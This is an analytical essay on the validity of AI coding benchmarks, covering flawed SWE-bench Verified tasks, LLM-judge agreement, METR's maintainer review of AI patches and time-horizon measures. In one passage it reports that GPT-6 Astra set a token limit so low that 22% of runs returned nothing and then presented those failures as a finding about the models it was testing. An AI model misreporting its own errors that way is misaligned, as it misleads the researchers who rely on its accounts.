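OpenAI took more care than most in 2024. It hired 93 developers with Python experience and tested each one on tasks from a set of 50 that its own engineers had labelled. Three developers then rated each candidate task, and OpenAI removed any task that received even one serious rating, which excluded 68.3% of the candidates. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, partly because of this review. But OpenAI's 2026 audit, which covered only part of the benchmark, implies that at least 16.4% are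 flawed.

Three reviews can seem safer than they are. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks are faulty, that each reviewer misses 30% of faults, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. All three would miss a given fault only 2.7% of the time, so about 19 faulty tasks would survive along with the 300 sound ones, and about 6% of the surviving tasks would be faulty. For that share to be 16.4%, each reviewer would have to miss about 44% of faults. More likely, the mistakes weren't independent, and some faults are hard for anyone to notice.

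One example is the Pylint task, whose tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The instructions specifically warned annotators about tests that rely on a function name missing from the issue. Since the task was kept, all three annotators must have rated its tests as acceptable, meaning that at worst they were likely to miss "some unusual solutions". The annotators agreed well enough to keep the task, but their ratings were wrong by the standard of the later audit.

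The definitions can also have a gap. The main question about tests was whether they would accept all reasonable solutions. The possibility that tests would also accept wrong solutions came up only under "other issues" at the end. Three careful reviewers could therefore approve a test suite that let wrong patches through, a fault that stronger tests later exposed in many of these tasks.

The 2026 audit can be questioned too. OpenAI had a second team recheck the faults that engineers reported, but it doesn't mention rechecking the tasks they approved. The 2026 reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard than the earlier ones.

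### What adjudication can hide

In the example with 100 traces, the share counted as flawed depends on how the 15 disagreements are resolved. If a trace counts as flawed only when both annotators flagged it, the share is 5%. If one flag is enough, as in OpenAI's 2024 review, it is 20%. An adjudicator who decides case by case could arrive at any figure in between, and a paper that reports only the final figure would not show this range.

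Some disagreements between annotators come from mistakes, such as overlooking a line of code. Others come from ambiguity in the task. For example, two engineers may both notice that a test requires something the task description leaves out, but disagree about whether a competent developer would have inferred it from nearby code. Adjudication gives that task a single label without resolving the ambiguity, so it is better to mark the task as disputed and report the models' scores with and without it.

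In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that the fault categories chosen by its AI agents overlapped with those chosen by human engineers in 74% of cases. This partial agreement is hard to interpret because the figure is not corrected for chance, and the engineers often chose several categories for one task, which makes an overlap more likely. If the engineers had chosen two of the four main categories at random for each task, half of the agents' choices would have matched by chance.

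The engineers also formed a first opinion on their own but could consult the agents' analysis before assigning their final labels. If the 74% is based on those labels, it may overstate how often people and agents reach the same view independently. Publishing the engineers' first opinions would show whether it does.

### Can language models do the labelling?

Models are much cheaper than expert annotators, and in some recent studies their labels closely match human ones. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a model judge classified 100 reasoning traces as mainly attempting to solve a mathematics problem or concluding that it was unsolvable. The judge's kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.94, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.96. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether reported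 security flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students assessed 50 sampled reports without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48.

Model judges do worse when a label needs more interpretation. *BiasTrace* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to label behaviours in reasoning traces. Kappa with human labels was 0.64 to 0.84 for some behaviours, such as overthinking, and 0.30 to 0.46 for others. The study dropped two further behaviours because agreement was below 0.30. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a model rated developers' prompts on 80 items. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.526 for how much context a prompt gave but 0.316 for whether it explained how to verify the result.

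A model's low agreement with human coders may be partly due to inconsistent human labels. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) sorted research papers into 22 problem areas. Two human coders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.624, while the model's kappa with them ranged from 0.640 to 0.801. The model is therefore a plausible substitute for one of these coders, but the figures don't show that either its labels or theirs were correct.

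Judges are also better at comparing models than at judging single traces. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested how agents plan experiments, had two language models score the agents' predictive reasoning. Their average score for each agent correlated at 0.862 with one expert's and 0.920 with the other's. On individual traces, the correlations were 0.590 and 0.723. The two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.940 for agents and 0.651 for traces. The correlations are higher for agents because random errors on single traces partly cancel out in an average.

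Consistent labelling errors don't cancel out over many tasks. Le and colleagues found kappas of 0.75 and 0.72 between their own labels and those of two model judges, then used the judges on another 1,136 tasks. People had found a potentially useful speed improvement in 67.9% of a random sample, but the judges found one in 73.9% and 76.1% of the remaining tasks. The larger gap is probably not due to chance alone, so at least one judge seems to have reported too many improvements.

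The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code and added irrelevant cues to the prompt without changing the code. A distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.46% to 62.51%. One open model returned a usable verdict only about 44% of the time.

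Using several models only partly protects against wrong answers. *AgentStripes* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahmed and others in which agreement between models predicted agreement with people across ten software engineering tasks. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning. But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models with the same biases can reliably agree on a wrong answer, much as three human reviewers can.

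### Checking a judge before using its labels

The human sample has to be large enough to reveal the judge's errors. *Solver to System* (2026) used a judge to decide whether models had correctly explained why a piece of scientific code was invalid. One expert checked 20 cases and agreed with the judge at least 90% of the time in the main categories. If the expert agreed on 18 of 20, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

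Researchers also need separate samples for choosing a judge and testing it. For each labelling task, *SWE-chat* compared 9 to 11 models and two to four prompts on the same 100 human-labelled items. If 20 combinations of model and prompt were all 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score about 87% on 100 items by luck. *BiasTrace* avoided this problem by choosing its judge on one group of human-labelled traces and testing it on another.

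More human annotators help too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes the alternative annotator test, a method by Calderon and others for deciding when a model may replace human annotators. The test requires at least three human annotators, because researchers need to know how much people disagree with each other to judge whether a model disagrees with them unusually often.

Even an imperfect judge can give a good estimate if researchers correct for its errors. Let g be the share of traces it flags as flawed, c the share of truly flawed traces it catches, and w the share of sound traces it wrongly flags. The true share of flawed traces is then:

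f = (g − w) / (c − w)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of a model's traces, and a human-labelled sample shows that it catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The corrected estimate of the flawed share is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. Suppose the judge also flags 30% of a second model's traces and still catches 90% of the flawed ones, but wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones because that model writes in an unusual style. The corrected estimate for the second model is 14%. The two models have the same flag rate but quite different rates of flawed reasoning, so researchers need a human-labelled sample from each model they compare.

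## Do scores predict work outside the benchmark?

A model that solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified would probably do about as well on similar issues from the same 12 projects. The uncertainty in that prediction comes mainly from sampling, and the standard errors described earlier cover much of it. Even a bigger sample of benchmark tasks wouldn't show whether the model could take over most of a developer's repair work, which readers often infer from the score. Developers often start from an incomplete request, revise their code after review and maintain it for years, and the benchmark doesn't test these things. To test the inference, researchers need an outside criterion, such as whether a project would accept the patch or whether developers finish their work sooner.

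### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. Two of the four maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

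The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks that projects normally apply to every change, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the models, because projects often expect a fix to include tests.

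For each model, METR compared the share of tasks where the patch passed the benchmark's tests with the share where a maintainer accepted the patch. It counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the share accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed.

Part of that gap comes from the maintainers' strictness. METR had them review a random sample of 47 original human patches that the projects had already merged (adopted into the main code), and they accepted only about 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score a model could reasonably be expected to reach and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the average gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

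### How much depends on the 68%?

The adjustment matches the earlier formula for test errors if maintainers reject 32% of good patches (r = 0.32) and never accept a bad one (a = 0). The second assumption favours the models. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw score of 34% would correspond to a true rate of (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. However, some maintainers may have recognised human patches from their own project, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted scores too low.

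The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The raw and adjusted gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, patches passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and maintainers accepted a patch on about 23%. The adjusted gap would therefore be about 16 points if the baseline were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. Strict reviewing alone is thus a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap's size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

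The same figures give an adjusted acceptance rate of about 33%, so a little over 40% of the patches that passed the tests would not be accepted. METR's summary rounds this to "roughly half".

METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as acceptable if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this bar, so the scores need a much smaller correction. The models again scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

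### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Some rejected patches passed the tests even though they left the reported fault unfixed or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Stronger tests would catch many patches of the first kind but few of the second, since tests check what code does, not how easy it is to change.

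The mix of these reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus's rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude 4 Opus, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Two models with the same benchmark score can evidently leave a reviewer with different amounts of work.

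METR estimates that the maintainers' score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the tests' score, but treats this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Counting only models that were the best available at release reduces the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the gap between the two scores seemed to narrow.

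Even if the gap did widen, passing patches may not have become less acceptable. The test score rose from about 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest. If 42% of passing patches had not been good enough to merge throughout, the gap would have grown from 13 to 28 points over about 15 months, or roughly 12 points a year, which is close to METR's estimate.

Each model in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person whose patch is rejected for its style usually corrects and resubmits it. Better prompts might also remove many of the quality problems, so METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do. The issues were old, all the agents used one harness, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025.

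### One valid patch in 27, or flaws in 59.4%?

Counting every failed patch as rejected is fair only if the tests rarely reject good patches. METR checked this by having maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. The two results come from different samples and answer different questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

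OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently, where faults were likely. METR's sample came from the failures of five models of very different strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone failed about 65 of the 95 tasks, and weak models fail many tasks that have no faults.

OpenAI's engineers also judged whether a task's tests or description had a fault, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. If a task has an unfair test but the model's patch is wrong for some other reason, only OpenAI's method would count the unfair test. A maintainer could also turn down a correct but untidy patch that had failed an unfair test.

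METR's figure is also imprecise, because with one case in 27, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. OpenAI's faulty tasks make up at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so the two figures would conflict little even if they were directly comparable.

Brand and Denain allowed for this kind of selection in their earlier estimate. They inspected 40 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They applied that rate only to the roughly 80 unsolved tasks, which gave an estimate that 6% of the whole benchmark was invalid. Including tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

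### Small fixes in familiar projects

SWE-bench Verified is also a selective sample of repair work. It includes only clearly described issues with a merged, tested fix, which makes automatic scoring more reliable but leaves out work developers have to do, such as finding out what a vague report means.

The remaining tasks are mostly small. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring.

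| Reviewers' estimate of the time needed | Share of tasks (%) | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8 | 50 |

Only three tasks got an estimate of more than four hours. The estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four tasks from the shortest group, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though they may have known the projects less well than the reviewers assumed. METR's maintainer study is also limited by small tasks. The human patches in its sample changed 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study that used METR staff as reviewers.

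Larger benchmarks can still differ from the work a company does. In November 2026, Eun compared 2,925 issues from Apache Fineract, an open-source banking system, with the 944 benchmark tasks whose labelling the previous section described. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-EVO and the Java part of SWE-PolyBench, not from SWE-bench Verified.

Eun was interested in requirements that must all be met at once. In one Fineract issue, staff can backdate a change to a loan so that it covers instalments the borrower has already paid. The software then has to recalculate the repayment schedule, keep the number of instalments the same and follow the standard accounting rules. An agent that only made the date field accept earlier dates would have finished a small part of the job.

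Of the 520 Fineract issues with a requirement about timing, 254 (49%) also had one about exact calculation. In the benchmarks, 5 of 86 did (6%). The obvious alternative explanation is that banking software calculates interest over time and most other software doesn't, and Eun accepts that the comparison can't rule this out. Eun also developed the categories from the Fineract issues, so they may suit that project better than the others. The difference matters to anyone who wants an agent to maintain loan software, but it is weak evidence about companies in general.

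Although simpler in some other respects, SWE-Bench Pro tasks averaged more labelled requirements than Fineract issues (2.47 against 1.78), probably because Scale AI added a list of requirements to each description. About 11% of the Fineract issues contained none of the labelled requirements, compared with 0.3% of the benchmark tasks, so a developer working on Fineract more often has to figure out what counts as finished.

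Eun also read the tests for four benchmark tasks. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires a script that converts users' existing chat restrictions to a new format. The test file checks the new permission rules but never runs the script. A patch without the conversion could pass those checks and still leave existing users with the wrong settings. In another task, for the music server Navidrome, the tests back up the database, wipe it and restore it, as the task description requires. Four hand-picked tasks can't show how often tests cover or miss what a description requires.

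### Do developers finish sooner?

An employer may care more about whether an agent helps people get more done than about whether its patches are acceptable. METR tested the effect of AI tools on productivity in a controlled trial with experienced open-source developers. The best models of early 2025 could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, but AI tools from that period slowed the developers down. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an online summary of METR's research, gives the slowdown as 19%.

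A slowdown is compatible with scores like these. Suppose a developer needs time T to do a task by hand, spends time o on instructing the agent and checking its work, and has to start again whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is:

o + (1 − p)T

The agent saves time only if o is less than pT. For a one-hour task, o must be under about 35 minutes if the agent succeeds 58% of the time, the average test score in METR's maintainer study. At the maintainers' adjusted rate of 33%, o must be under about 20 minutes. Overstating the success rate can therefore make an unhelpful tool look helpful. The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because a failed attempt may still contain something useful.

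The trial's result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their projects well, so the 19% figure doesn't measure the effect of current models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an update on the subject published that month.

### Tests on real jobs in 2026

In October 2026, Epoch AI used a different criterion, the standard it applies to its own employees. It gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

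That 65% isn't comparable with a pass rate, because it includes partial credit. The same work would have scored close to zero on a repository benchmark, which requires every test to pass. Hong and colleagues also warn that models may have met the easier criteria and missed the ones that matter most. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

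The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgement. This makes the test less informative about coding, and the test also reflects a single organisation's standards. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

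Results within coding are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A single figure for "coding ability" would hide differences this large.

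### Longer tasks are harder to measure with

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is meant to be easier to relate to real work than a pass rate. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new tasks with checkable answers.

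METR's researchers also tried tasks that rely on judgement, asking models to design new evaluations, which METR staff then rated. None of the designs was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year. A horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean a model can do every job that takes a person 27 hours.

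*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI also reports a gap in the same direction, with its models doing worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, and the companies' tasks may not be comparable with METR's.

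The time people take to complete a task is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

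Checking the scale against human completion times gets expensive as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a task set with 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

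### How quickly findings go out of date

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Its successor came out two and a half months later and reached about 12. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead. The new model solved most of the tasks, so the measurement had also become imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, but it had added harder tasks by then, so that figure can't settle which forecast was better.

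Replacing a test's tasks keeps it useful but means new scores are no longer comparable with older ones. Epoch, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its own work. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have learned to do, the average score can stay at 65% while models take over more of the job.

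METR's maintainer study is similarly out of date. The newest model it tested passed the tests on about 66% of the sampled tasks, while Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on the full benchmark by September 2026. If maintainers would reject 42% of Opus 5's passing patches, the gap between its test pass rate and its maintainer acceptance rate would be about 41 points. If better code had cut that share to 10%, the gap would be about 10 points. METR's measured gap of 24.2 points would be wrong for Opus 5 in either case, and finding out whether the gap has grown or shrunk would require a new round of reviews.
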